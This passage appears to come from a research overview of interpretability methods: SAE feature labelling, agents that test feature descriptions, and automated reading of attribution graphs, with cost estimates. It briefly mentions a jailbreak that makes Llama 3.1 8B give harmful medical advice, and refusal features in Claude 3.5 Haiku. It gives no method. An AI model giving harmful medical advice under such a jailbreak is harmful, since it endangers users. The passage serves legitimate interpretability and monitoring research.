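These figures compare whole SAEs, so they don't show that a particular well-described feature will steer badly. The correlation was also stronger, at 0.54, among the sparsest SAEs, though there were only 15 of them. A monitor that only reads an uncertainty signal doesn't need to steer with it.

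Some features may be easier to describe by their effects than by the texts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words about reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description. They expect descriptions of effects to scale better, because explaining what activates a feature in a very capable model may require retracing a difficult computation. A feature that makes a model hedge or decline could also be easier to describe by its effects.

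### Agents that test their own labels

Some researchers give the labelling to AI agents, which can run experiments as well as read excerpts. An agent from 2024 did this for neurons in vision models, and newer ones study the features of language models. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent proposes several descriptions of a feature. For each one, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, runs them through the model, and revises the description where it predicts wrongly. If two descriptions do equally well, the agent reports both.

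A revised description ranked above the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude Sonnet 4. These figures are weak evidence that the tests help, because the agent makes up to four revisions. If all five descriptions were equally good and ranked at random, a revision would come first 80% of the time. The corrected French label is better evidence.

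The agent in *From Input to Output* (2026) examines what activates a feature and how the feature affects the output in those contexts. This suits the search for uncertainty features well, because a feature for the model's own uncertainty should respond to questions the model can't answer and change how it replies. But the agent would still need a measure of the model's uncertainty, such as disagreement between sampled answers.

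### Reading attribution graphs

Interpreting an attribution graph requires labelling its features and explaining how they work together. Lindsey and colleagues report that when the method works, key mechanisms can "pop out in under ten minutes" to a trained eye, and the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours, though validation can take longer. They add that in many cases the method doesn't work.

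If a quarter of graphs give satisfying insight, and the failures take as long to read as the successes, each success takes four to eight hours of reading. A study of 100 questions would take 100 to 200 hours and explain about 25 of them. Lindsey and colleagues also call their feature labels very rough. To guard against hindsight, they chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions.

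Each graph covers a single prompt, so it can show why Claude 3.5 Haiku declined a question about Michael Batkin but not what makes the model decline questions in general. In their joint review with other organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues suggest that future work could automate merging graphs from many prompts. By the time of the review, users had generated over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, which would take 7,000 to 14,000 hours to read at one to two hours each.

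Language models can do much of the first reading of attribution graphs cheaply. The pipeline in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) costs 3 to 6 cents for a graph pruned to about 80 nodes and 61 cents for one with about 585. At those prices, annotating 1,000 graphs costs between $30 and $610, while a person would need 1,000 to 2,000 hours. The paper annotates graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia prompts and filters them for surprising behaviour. It treats the results as hypotheses to test.

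Other systems also check their labels. *ADAG* (2026) groups features by their influence in the graph, then uses one language model to describe each group and another to score the description. It reproduced an earlier human-led analysis of how a model names state capitals, and found interpretable groups behind a jailbreak that makes Llama 3.1 8B give harmful medical advice.

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features by fixed rules, then swaps groups between prompts and compares the effects with those of random groups of the same size from the same layers. This control matters because, in the informal experiment on Gemma 2 2B, random removals did about as much damage as targeted ones.

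A cheap annotator can't label features that are missing from the graph, such as the refusal features whose suppression led to Haiku's false answer about Andrej Karpathy. Annotating a second dense graph, from a similar question that the model declined to answer, would bring the total cost to about $1.22, but someone would still have to find the right question to compare.
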